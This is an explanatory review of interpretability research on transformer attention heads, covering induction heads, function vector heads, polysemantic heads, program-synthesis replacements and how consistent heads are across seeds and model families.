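The new description also explains part of the self-repair in the original circuit. When a researcher ablates the name movers, nothing predicts "Mary" any longer, so the copy suppression heads have nothing to suppress and stop lowering its score. Head 10.7 and the other negative name mover, 11.10, account for 39% of the self-repair by later heads in that experiment. The label "negative name mover" describes what these heads do on IOI prompts but gives no reason to expect them to stop when the name movers are ablated.

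### Induction beyond exact repeats

Anthropic researchers applied the same approach to a larger model, Claude Haiku 3.5. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for viewing what a head attends to across a broad sample of text. The tool displays heads on a scatter plot, and users usually start from a head at the extreme of some measure, so the examples aren't a random sample of heads.

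They found induction heads throughout the model. Those in early layers mostly match exact tokens, as in the textbook description. Some in the middle layers match more loosely. In a poem, one attends from "gleam" to the line break that followed "dream", although "gleam" hasn't occurred before and an ordinary induction head would have nothing to match. Other heads match words with their translations or opposites, or the first item of one list with the first item of another.

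The tool breaks a head's attention score down into pairs of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to. For "gleam", the strongest pair was roughly "an *ea* sound at the end of a line" and "a line break after an *ee* sound". The head then copied the line break, as in ordinary induction, so only the matching was loose.

We can still call this induction, but the standard test for induction heads measures attention between exact repeats, so it gives a low score to a head that mostly matches rhymes. A count of a model's "induction heads" therefore depends on whether the researcher means only heads that match exact repeats.

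### Heads with several jobs

Anthropic had earlier described an early-layer head that helps to work out how long the current line of text is. On a broad sample of text, Luger and colleagues found it doing three things:

- From a line break, it attends to the previous line break, which is the behaviour already known.
- In a year that the model receives as two tokens, such as "1" and "776", it attends from the second part to the first.
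- In a long word that the model receives in pieces, such as "interpret" and "ability", it attends from the later piece to the earlier one.

These three behaviours cover most of the head's observed activity. The head's internal activations also fell into three separate clusters, which is evidence that the differences are real and not just one reader's interpretation of the examples. A head with several distinct behaviours is usually called *polysemantic*.

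A description of a head's behaviour can be inexact even when the behaviour is real. From the examples of years, the head appeared to handle everything from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Nothing in the attention patterns or the feature analysis had pointed to this limit.

Anthropic had studied another head on multiple-choice questions, where it attends from the point where the model is about to answer to the correct option and copies that option's label. None of the ordinary text on which the head was most active contained a multiple-choice question. In dialogues and sentiment classification, for example, it seemed to do a broader version of the same job, finding something the model has marked as relevant and copying it when the model is about to mention it. Its activations were spread continuously, without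 separate clusters. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single broad job, but they aren't convinced because they can't yet describe that job precisely enough to test the description on new examples.

That caution seems right to me, because "copies relevant content" is so flexible that it's hard to think of an attention pattern that would count against it.

### A clean rule that explains only part of a head

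A third head shows why results from tidy experiments call for caution. It is in the middle layers and often attends between places and people. Luger and colleagues suspected that it attends to the odd one out, so they wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as "all cities in" some country, with one foreign city among them. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more strongly from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others.

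Up to that point, the name "odd-one-out head" had better support than many published names. But when the researchers went back to ordinary text, the rule didn't fit well. Some examples contained no places, and in others all the places came from the same region.

One of the puzzling examples turned out to follow the rule. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to that "a", so the head was in effect attending from one country to another. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they used the other 51 African countries instead, the median was 0.27, well above the value for Zambia but far below the value for Ivory Coast.

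The rule describes something real, but Luger and colleagues think it is only part of what the head does with places. This also means that someone reading attention patterns can misjudge a head because the relevant information isn't in the word at that position.

### One job spread over several heads

The reverse problem, which researchers call *attention superposition*, would be a behaviour that is spread over several heads and becomes clear only when we look at them together. Each head might have a sensible name and still contribute to a behaviour that none of the names describe. Luger and colleagues suspect that this happens but know of no confirmed example in a real language model, though researchers have produced forms of it in toy models.

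An attention head can have several jobs without superposition. An MLP neuron always writes along the same direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later components need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish them. An attention head can write in many directions. It could use one for years and another for line breaks, and a later component could distinguish them from this head's output alone. Luger and colleagues haven't established which of these arrangements the line-width head uses.

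For safety work, superposition would be the more worrying problem. Someone who looks at enough text has a reasonable chance of noticing that a head has several jobs, but inspecting heads one at a time might never reveal a behaviour spread thinly over twenty of them.

### Whether a name from one task misleads

McDougall and colleagues argue that narrow studies, though easier to do, can mislead researchers because a hypothesis about a component may hold on a few prompts and fail elsewhere. Luger and colleagues say that a head's behavior on the full range of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

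Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, object to the way heads are named. Researchers usually pick a task, find the heads that matter for it, and name them after the task or the pattern they show on it. Cho and colleagues think this produces an ever-growing dictionary of separate entries that doesn't show how two heads are related, and that it fails when one head does several things.

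They suggest reading a head's functions from its weights. The score that decides how much position $i$ attends to position $j$ can be split into a sum:

$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_m \lambda_m \,(x_i^{\top} q_m)(k_m^{\top} x_j).$$

Each term adds to the score when position $i$ has the property that $q_m$ detects and position $j$ has the property that $k_m$ detects. The coefficient $\lambda_m$ sets how much that match counts. Different terms can have different interpretations, so the head doesn't need a single name.

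An automated system described one pair in a head of Llama 3.2-1B as matching words about festivals with months, holidays and seasonal events. For example, the head attends from "pumpkin" to "Halloween", and Cho and colleagues weakened this attention by setting that pair's $\lambda$ to zero. But another pair in the same head responds to phrases like "from [place]". Someone who had studied the head only on texts about October would have concluded that it handles Halloween and missed its response to these phrases.

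Cho and colleagues note that automated systems can write plausible descriptions of random features, so a good score for a description is weak evidence. Many of the directions they tested scored zero. The ablation is better evidence, but it tests the examples they chose to show.

The old names are defensible, because a narrow study can still describe a real mechanism correctly. "Negative name mover" was accurate on the prompts where Wang and colleagues used it, and copy suppression explains that behaviour without contradicting it. Similarly, the discovery that the line-width head also handles years does not invalidate the account of its role in line breaks.

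I think this defence works for explanations of the original task but fails for almost any other use. Suppose an engineer removed head 10.7 because it works against the correct name. Name completion might improve, but the model would get worse at ordinary text. Or suppose a monitor treated activity in the line-width head as a sign that the model is formatting text. The monitor would give a false alarm whenever somebody mentioned 1776. Either mistake could happen even if the original finding were correct, because nobody had measured what else the head does.

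### Replacing heads with short programs

A more demanding test of a description is to write it as a program, replace the head with the program and see whether the model still works. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) did this in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They showed a language model examples of a head's attention patterns and asked it to write a Python function that predicts those patterns from the text alone. They generated programs for 1,664 heads in four models, at a total cost of about $150.

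They scored each program by the overlap between its predicted attention and the head's real attention. They compared the two values for each token, then divided the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. If a head puts 0.8 of its attention on one token and 0.2 on another, and the program puts all of it on the first, the score is $0.8 / (1.0 + 0.2)$, or about 0.67.

Each head then got the best-fitting program in the whole library. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, this was a program written for a different head. The library evidently contains many general patterns, and a good fit doesn't mean that the program captures anything distinctive about the head.

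Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs, starting with the heads that the programs fit best, raised perplexity by an average of as little as 16% across GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama 3B. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The texts were simple children's stories, of the kind used to write the programs. On multiple-choice questions about science and everyday reasoning, performance didn't drop significantly until 30–40% of the heads had been replaced.

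Many of these heads were doing very little, so replacing them with readable code explains less of the model than it may seem to. Hayes and colleagues also tried setting the same heads to zero. In TinyLlama, zeroing fewer than about a quarter of the heads raised perplexity no more than replacing them with programs did. On the multiple-choice questions, the two methods gave nearly the same results in GPT-2 until about half of its heads had been replaced or zeroed. Hayes and colleagues think the heads replaced earliest are largely attention sinks, which a one-line program can imitate and the model can nearly do without.

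The programs do better than zeroing once the replacement reaches heads that matter more, and in GPT-2 and Llama 3B they raised perplexity less than zeroing at every level tested. The details of the pattern also matter, since programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads replaced, much more than zeroing those heads did.

A program also replaces only the head's attention pattern, and the original weights still determine what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. So a successful replacement supports a claim like "this head attends to the previous token" but not one like "this head raises the score of the name it attends to".

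Because the programs take only the text as input, they are least suited to imitating some of the heads with the most interesting names. Head 10.7, for example, attends to different places depending on which token the rest of the model is about to predict, so a program would have to predict the next token itself to imitate the head properly.

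## Watching training: do induction heads explain in-context learning?

Induction heads have done better so far than most named heads. For example, circuits for continuing a repeated sequence carried over between every pair of variants that Rai and colleagues tried. But the best-known claim about them goes far beyond repetition. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text without any change to its weights. Much of their evidence came from following models through training.

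### Induction on random tokens

Take four random tokens, "lamp", "seven", "moss" and "quit", and start repeating them.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | lamp | seven | moss | quit | lamp | seven | moss |
| Record left by the previous token head | none | after "lamp" | after "seven" | after "moss" | after "quit" | after "lamp" | after "seven" |

At position 5, the model has to predict "seven". The induction head forms a query from the current token, "lamp", and compares it with the records. The best match is at position 2, so the head copies the token there, "seven", which raises its logit.

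At position 6, the same steps lead to position 3 and "moss". During the first round there is nothing to match, so the circuit can't help.

Researchers use such sequences to look for induction heads. If $s$ tokens repeat, and $A_{ij}$ is a head's attention from position $i$ to position $j$, then its prefix matching score is

$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1}.$$

In the example, the score is the average of $A_{5,2}$, $A_{6,3}$ and $A_{7,4}$, and a head that always attends to the right position scores 1. Olsson and colleagues count a head as an induction head if it attends in this way and raises the logit of the token it attends to.

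That definition doesn't specify how the head finds the right position. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second method, in which an earlier head passes on the *position* of the previous "lamp" and the induction head attends to the position after it. The weights give some support to the standard method. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured how much the directions one head writes to overlap with the directions a later head uses for matching. In a two-layer model, the overlap was large only between the two previous token heads and the strongest induction head. In GPT-2 small, the previous token heads 4.11 and 5.6 overlapped strongly with induction heads.

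### Two meanings of in-context learning

People often use "in-context learning" to mean learning a task from examples in the prompt, also called few-shot learning. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should continue with "Cairo".

Olsson and colleagues used a different meaning, which is that models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. A model's loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token. They compared the average loss at the 50th and 500th tokens:

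$$L_{50} - L_{500}.$$

Later papers call this the token-loss difference. A value of 0.4 means the probability of the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50, since $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$. Olsson and colleagues preferred this measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, though they accepted that it can't isolate any particular behaviour.

### The case for induction heads

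"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" analysed 34 models at many points in training. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 in a narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes. They can't form induction heads because the mechanism needs two layers of attention.

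Individual predictions changed as induction would suggest. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at finishing "Dursleys", which occurs repeatedly, and worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that each head's key, the vector that queries are compared with, mixed information from a token and the one before it:

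$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

The model learns $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. The mixing makes induction possible in a single layer. With this change, one-layer models showed the improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier than before.

They also ablated heads in small models. In those without MLPs, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads.

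They had no ablations for their full-scale models, so there they relied partly on examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one induction head also attended from a French or German sentence to the matching place in an earlier English version. Another worked on invented lines such as "July lion: 0", where the number depended on whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. Just before the model predicted the number, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. They also argued that the mechanism could in principle match abstract features instead of exact tokens, and that the training measurements looked much the same in small and large models.

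Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence as follows.

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues described their overall case for large models as preliminary and indirect. By 2025, other researchers were describing induction heads as the prevailing explanation of *few-shot* learning, a different claim from the one Olsson and colleagues had mainly tested.

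### What a simultaneous jump can show about cause

Two abrupt changes that coincide in dozens of models are probably connected, but induction heads needn't be the cause of everything that improved. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the changes may instead occur when a model learns to use the output of one layer in another, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form together. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, so changes could look simultaneous when one came first.

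The experiment with the altered architecture is better evidence than timing alone, but the alteration gives every head easier access to the previous token, which could help mechanisms other than induction.

Alternatively, the token-loss difference may mostly measure copying. Text is full of repeated names and phrases, so a model that learns to copy them will predict tokens better late in a document even if it has learned nothing else. In that case induction heads would cause the jump, but the jump would be weak evidence about other uses of context.

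The mechanisms behind in-context learning may also change between the jump and the end of training. The token-loss difference stays at about 0.4 while the model's predictions at both positions keep improving, so other mechanisms could take over without changing it. Olsson and colleagues therefore considered their claim better supported at the time of the jump than for a finished model. Ablating heads in a finished model also doesn't show which ones it needed while learning, since a head might be essential early on and do very little later.

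In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues studied how induction heads form in a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and found that only three of these account for the head's emergence. The time the head takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length. These results help explain when an induction head appears, but not which other abilities depend on it.

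### Function vector heads and few-shot learning

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function vector heads, they:

1. averaged each head's output over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving the opposite of a word;
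2. made faulty prompts by shuffling the answers among the examples;
3. inserted the head's average output into its run on a faulty prompt and measured how much more probable the right answer became.

In seven models, no head was in the top 2% on both this score and an attention score for induction. In the other five, the two top groups overlapped by 5–15%. But the two scores were related. In most models, function vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function vector score.

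This relationship matters for ablations, because removing the best induction heads may also remove heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations, keeping the top 2% of function vector heads when they removed induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when they removed function vector heads. They replaced the outputs of up to 20% of a model's heads with their averages and tested the model on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

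In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did, while removing the remaining function vector heads still lowered it substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects, so anyone who studied only that model would have missed the difference.

The result was the reverse for the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function vector heads, although the gap shrank as models grew.

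The comparison on few-shot tasks somewhat favors function vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for helping with such tasks. They chose induction heads for where they attend in random text. Using separate tasks for selection and testing reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The exclusion rule also keeps any head that does both jobs from being ablated with the induction heads, so its contribution never counts as induction. The ablations show that induction heads without a strong function vector role matter little for few-shot learning in the larger models, which is narrower than saying that induction doesn't matter.

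### From induction head to function vector head

Yin and Steinhardt also looked at eight training checkpoints for each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction.

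Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. Learning induction first could make the more complex mechanism easier to learn. Or the heads may come to do both jobs, and their induction scores fall because their attention is divided. They think the ablations count against the second explanation, because function vector heads with low induction scores are still important. The first explanation doesn't account for the function vector heads that never had high induction scores.

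Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, well before function vector heads appeared. Function vector heads therefore probably don't explain the first part of the rise. Induction heads might, but the evidence for that is again only that the two happened at about the same time.

### Ablations that favour induction heads

The strongest evidence on the other side is from Crosbie and Shutova (2024), *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They gave Llama-3-8B examples labelled "Foo" if they followed a pattern, such as "X H X H", and "Bar" if they didn't, such as "Z E W F". They then ablated the heads with the highest prefix matching scores. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers.

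They also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that came right after earlier tokens similar to the current one. This tests the induction pattern more directly than removing whole heads. The table gives percentage accuracy with ten examples; guessing would give 50%.

| Task | Full model | Top 3% of induction heads ablated | Only their induction attention blocked | Random 3% of heads ablated |
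|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating letters | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| A letter followed by three of another | 91.5 | 52.9 | 58.9 | 84.6 |
| Word pairs, such as a fruit and an animal | 99.4 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |

Ablating 1% of the heads, about ten, reduced accuracy on alternating letters to 59.7%. On ordinary language tasks, ablating induction heads left the model with little benefit from the examples in its prompt.

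Yin and Steinhardt object that ablations like these don't separate induction heads from function vector heads. The blocking experiment partly addresses this, since it removes only a particular pattern of attention and leaves the rest of the head intact. But a head might also attend to the same labels to gather information for a function vector. Blocking that attention would then damage both mechanisms.

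The choice of tasks probably explains part of the disagreement. In the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks, the right label is already in the prompt, so the model can find a similar example and copy its label. When the answer is "Cairo" and the prompt lists only other capitals, the model can't get the answer by copying.

*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) had already provided weaker evidence for a connection in a much larger model, the 66-billion-parameter OPT. As Crosbie and Shutova summarise it, the study reported that some of the heads that mattered most for few-shot tasks also had high prefix matching scores. It didn't ablate the induction heads as a group to measure their contribution.

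Induction heads may also depend on heads with other roles, so they may not fully explain an ability that relies on them. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "context matching" heads, whose outputs indicate which hidden pattern a sequence is following. Ablating them made the model predict less well from context and made its induction heads attend less accurately. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, ablating the same number of other heads had almost no effect.

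### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Olsson and colleagues' translation head scored only 0.20 on their own measure of copying, compared with 0.89 for the head they chose to illustrate literal copying. It may have been closer to what Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, call a concept induction head, which copies the meaning of a whole word.

To find heads that copy whole words, Feucht and colleagues used words that a model receives in several pieces, such as "waxwing" as "w", "ax" and "wing". They tested whether a head's output, just before the word reappeared, made its *second* piece more probable. This would suggest that the head carries the whole word rather than copying one token at a time. To find ordinary token induction heads, they tested whether a head's output made the next token in a random sequence more probable. The two rankings of heads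 had little overlap in any of the four models, which had around 7 or 8 billion parameters.

In Llama-2-7b, ablating token induction heads ruined the model's ability to copy nonsense but left translation intact. Ablating concept induction heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but not nonsense copying. The model could still copy lists of English words after either ablation, presumably because either kind of head is enough for that task. Two other models behaved similarly, but the effect of ablating token heads was less clear in Pythia.

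With 32 token induction heads ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it had been asked to copy. "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" became "I have reread my comments on his lines". If someone ablated these heads to stop a model from repeating confidential text, the model would still reveal much of the text's content in different words.

Feucht and colleagues distinguished concept heads from function vector heads by moving their outputs between prompts. They took the outputs of concept heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translated another word from Japanese to Chinese, and the model produced the Chinese for "child". When they moved the outputs of function vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian.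 These heads seem to carry information that can be reused in other prompts, unlike those that Quirke tested. One possible reason for the difference is that Quirke moved the outputs of at most five heads at a time, while word meanings transferred best with about 80.

Concept heads and function vector heads aren't completely separate, because in each of the two Llama models the same head ranks first in both groups. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the strongest concept heads copied tokens early in training, but this was less clear in Pythia.

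### Training a model with less reason to copy

Testing whether few-shot learning depends on induction heads forming first requires changing the training. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same 41.7 billion tokens. They trained one normally. For the other, they used a method they call Hapax, which ignores the loss on every token that a model could have predicted by finding the same pair of tokens earlier in the text. This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss, though the model still received them as input.

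By the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the normal model's. Training on fewer tokens doesn't explain the gap by itself. At step 5,000, the normal model scored 93.7%, a model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens scored 93.5%, and the Hapax model scored 13.3%. Twelve of the normal model's 128 heads reached a prefix matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, and their scores rose suddenly. Only one head in the Hapax model reached that level, and its score rose gradually.

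The Hapax model could still learn from few-shot examples. Şahin and colleagues tested both models on 34 tasks that require generating an answer, such as translating a word or naming a capital. Average accuracy was 20.6% for the normal model and 19.5% for the Hapax model. Some prompts included the right answer among their examples. When the researchers excluded it, the normal model's accuracy fell to 15.1% and the Hapax model's rose to 22.1%.

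The second pair of numbers probably overstates how well Hapax does. Its training ignored cases where copying would have been right but kept those where copying would have been wrong, which favored avoiding repetition. Six of the ten heads with the highest prefix matching scores lowered the logit of the token that copying would predict. Avoiding repetition helps on prompts whose answers never appear among the examples. This explanation fits the results on the three tasks about whole sentences, where Hapax scored 9.4% on the standard prompts and 18.1% when the answer was excluded. The important finding is that Hapax did about as well as the normal model overall, not that it did better.

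Both models were also quite weak, with translation accuracy below 7%, and the main comparison used one run of each. Two further pairs of runs and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

Function vector heads still developed in the Hapax model and still mattered for its few-shot performance. This is evidence against the idea that they can develop only after many strong induction heads suddenly form. They may still need some induction, because the Hapax model kept about a third of the normal model's copying accuracy and one strong prefix matching head. Training also ended at step 19,900, not long after function vector heads had appeared in Yin and Steinhardt's Pythia models, so induction might still affect how well they develop later.

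### The jump without the repeated tokens

Şahin and colleagues then returned to the token-loss difference. Across all text, it jumped in the normal model, as Olsson and colleagues had found, and got worse in the Hapax model. But on only those texts where copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token, the normal model had no sudden jump either, and the two models were statistically indistinguishable.

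The jump was therefore mostly an improvement in copying. This supports Olsson and colleagues on in-context learning as they define it, because repeated phrases are a large part of why later tokens are easier to predict. But it leaves much less reason to treat the jump as the start of in-context learning in general. Ablations still suggest that induction heads are important for few-shot tasks that can be solved by finding a similar example and copying its label. For tasks whose answer isn't in the prompt, function vector heads are the better-supported explanation in models with more than a billion parameters, though it is still unclear whether a model could learn such tasks without induction heads.

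## Comparing seeds, sizes and model families

Most named heads were found in models trained only once. GPT-2 small has a name mover at head 9.9, but training the same architecture on the same text from another random starting point, called a seed, would produce different weights. The retrained model might have its name mover at a different head or choose between names by a different method. Either result would refute the claim that head 9.9 is a name mover in models of this kind, but only a different method would also undermine the circuit as an explanation of how they perform the task.

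### Three kinds of sameness

The narrowest claim is that the head at a given position does the same job in two models. There is no reason to expect head numbers within a layer to match, because a layer adds up its heads' outputs and the order of a sum makes no difference. Swapping the weights of heads 9.3 and 9.9, for example, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Layer numbers mean more, because a head can use only the outputs of earlier layers.

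A broader claim is that both models contain a head of the same type, wherever it is. An even broader claim is that the types of head work together to carry out the same algorithm in both models. Two models could both have name movers but direct them to the right name in different ways.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* divides the question further by proposing five kinds of correspondence, based on how neuroscientists compare cell types between animals. The table shows how each one applies to induction heads.

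| Correspondence | What two models would have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | Each has a head that attends to what followed the current token last time |
| Positional | The heads are in the same layer, or equally deep in the model |
| Developmental | The heads form after a similar amount of training |
| Relational | The heads take their input from a previous token head in an earlier layer |
| Configurational | The heads' weights have a similar geometry |

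Saying that two heads do the same thing requires only functional correspondence. The other kinds of correspondence make the match more convincing, and each can fail independently.

### Where the heads are

The same paper tests two of the five on heads that attend to the preceding token. It uses Pythia, a family of models trained at many sizes on the same text, with nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Strong attention to the preceding token tended to appear at around training step 1,000 of 143,000, whatever the seed or size. Its position in the model varied more. In the smallest models it appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and positions matched only weakly between sizes.

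The curves have an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of one size and 0.95 between sizes, but these correlations don't show that the timing matches closely. Each curve starts low and rises steeply once, so any two would correlate well even if one rose somewhat later. Twelve of the 16 snapshots also come from the first 1,000 steps. The slightly earlier and stronger development of the behaviour in larger models is more informative than the correlations. The test records only where heads attend, and a head that attends to the preceding token may not pass on which token it was.

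A function can move from one head to another even within a single training run. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, 5.9, lost that function near the end of training, as head 11.0 became better at it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed fairly steady throughout. So a developer who trains a model further can't assume that a named head still has the same function just because the model's abilities haven't changed.

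### Matching heads between retrained models

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured how well heads match across a much larger set of retrained models. They used 26 architectures with 2 to 12 layers. They trained 24 of these 50 times each, from different seeds, and the other two, both versions of GPT-2 small, 5 times each.

To score head $h$ in model $m$, they compared its attention weights with those of every head in the same layer of another model $n$, kept the best match, and averaged over the other models:

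$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\cos\left(A^{m}_{h}(p),\,A^{n}_{g}(p)\right)$$

$A^{m}_{h}(p)$ is the table of attention weights that head $h$ produces on prompt $p$, written as one vector. $P$ is a set of 100 prompts, $g$ runs over the candidate heads, and $N$ is the number of trained copies. A score of 1 means every copy has a head with the same attention pattern. The score uses the best match because head numbers are arbitrary.

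In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Other deep models also had lower scores near the middle, and the dip was larger in deeper models. Allowing heads to match across layers raised the scores only slightly, so most of the mismatch doesn't come from the same pattern appearing in a neighbouring layer. Longer prompts lowered the scores.

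How closely heads match between seeds also depends partly on how the models are trained. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, so Bali and colleagues retrained the models with AdamW, an optimiser whose weight decay keeps weights from growing too large. This clearly raised the stability scores in the deeper models and barely changed how well they predicted text. A figure like 0.70 therefore shouldn't be carried over to models trained differently.

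These scores compare where heads attend, not what they do with the information, so a high score doesn't establish that two heads have the same named role. A name mover and a negative name mover could match closely, although they have opposite effects on the answer.

It can also miss a role that has survived. A head may read information from an unrelated word, as with the "a" in the text about Zambia, because an earlier head put the information there. If a retrained model put it at a different word, the later head would have to attend to that word to play the same role, and its score would fall.

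The contrast between layers may also arise partly because heads in some layers are less varied, which would raise their scores. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers resemble one another, while those in the middle are more distinctive. If all eight heads in a layer attend mostly to the first token, each will closely match a head in any other copy of the model, regardless of what it outputs. Subtracting the similarity between unrelated heads of the same layer would give a fairer comparison.

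They also report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads that write to it. That would make sense if different sets of heads can produce a similar total. However, they measured the residual stream with a different statistic, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. The results are good evidence that attention patterns in the middle layers depend on the seed, but they don't show how many roles or algorithms depend on it.

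### Types that recur

Successor heads provide some of the best evidence that a type recurs in different model families. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, defined the type by what a head writes, using this test:

1. Pass a token such as "Monday" through the model's embedding and first MLP.
2. Apply the head's OV matrix, as if the head attended only to that token.
3. Convert the result into logits.
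4. Check whether "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day of the week.

Gould and colleagues tested whether attention heads map a token to the next one in its sequence, using tokens including numerals, number words, ordinals, months, letters and abbreviated dates. A head that does this for more than half of the tokens is a successor head. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters.

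A head is unlikely to meet the threshold by chance. One that ranked the days at random would pass for one day in seven, and one that ranked the numerals from 1 to 200 at random would pass for one numeral in 200. But numerals make up about two thirds of the basic list, so a head that could increment only numerals would still qualify. Gould and colleagues break the scores down by type of sequence for three of the models.

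They also looked for a shared representation behind the shared behaviour. In Pythia-1.4B, they learned to split a token's vector into one part for its place in a sequence and another for the sequence it belongs to. Roman numerals weren't among the tokens used to learn the split, yet combining the place of "III" with the sequence of "Monday" gave "Wednesday". There were exceptions. For example, combining the place of "I" with the sequence of "one" gave "nine", because the model treats a lone "I" as the ninth letter of the alphabet.

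The successor head didn't always increment these recombined vectors correctly, so it must depend on information that the split doesn't capture. Gould and colleagues saw similar number representations in other models and say their evidence supports a *weak* form of universality.

Tigges and colleagues found that other named types of attention head recur within the Pythia family. Using published tests for each type, they saw name movers form between 2 and 8 billion training tokens in models of different sizes. Induction heads mostly formed soon after 2 billion tokens, which matches earlier work on training.

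Even so, the same type of head can help with a task in one model and hurt in another, so its presence alone isn't enough to predict its effect. On IOI prompts, copy suppression heads work against the correct answer, "Mary", in GPT-2 small but help in Pythia. By the time these heads run, Pythia already gives both names high scores, and the heads suppress "John", the name that occurs more often.

### The same algorithm with different heads

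For this reason, Tigges and colleagues also tested how the types connect. They worked out the IOI circuit of a fully trained Pythia-160M and chose three links to follow through training. With path patching, they measured:

- how much of the heads' direct effect on the logit difference comes from name movers and copy suppression heads;
- how much of the earlier heads' influence on the name movers comes from S-inhibition heads;
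- how much of the influence on the S-inhibition heads comes from induction and duplicate token heads.

A score of 70% on the first link would mean that heads of no known type account for the other 30%. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the score on the first link stayed above 70% and the other scores were generally above 50%. No score changed dramatically when individual heads gained or lost their roles.

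After head 4.6 in Pythia-160M stopped moving names, the same kinds of head still supplied most of the influence at each step. This is the strongest evidence so far that the algorithm doesn't depend on the particular heads that carry it out.

The measurements are less strict for the third link than for the first. A head had to pass a copying test to count as a name mover, but a head feeding the S-inhibition heads needed only an above-average score for induction or duplicate tokens, although Tigges and colleagues also inspected these heads by hand. The scores also measure only how much influence passes between types of head, so two models could match on all three while sending partly different signals. GPT-2 small itself seems to send partly different signals depending on the order of the names.

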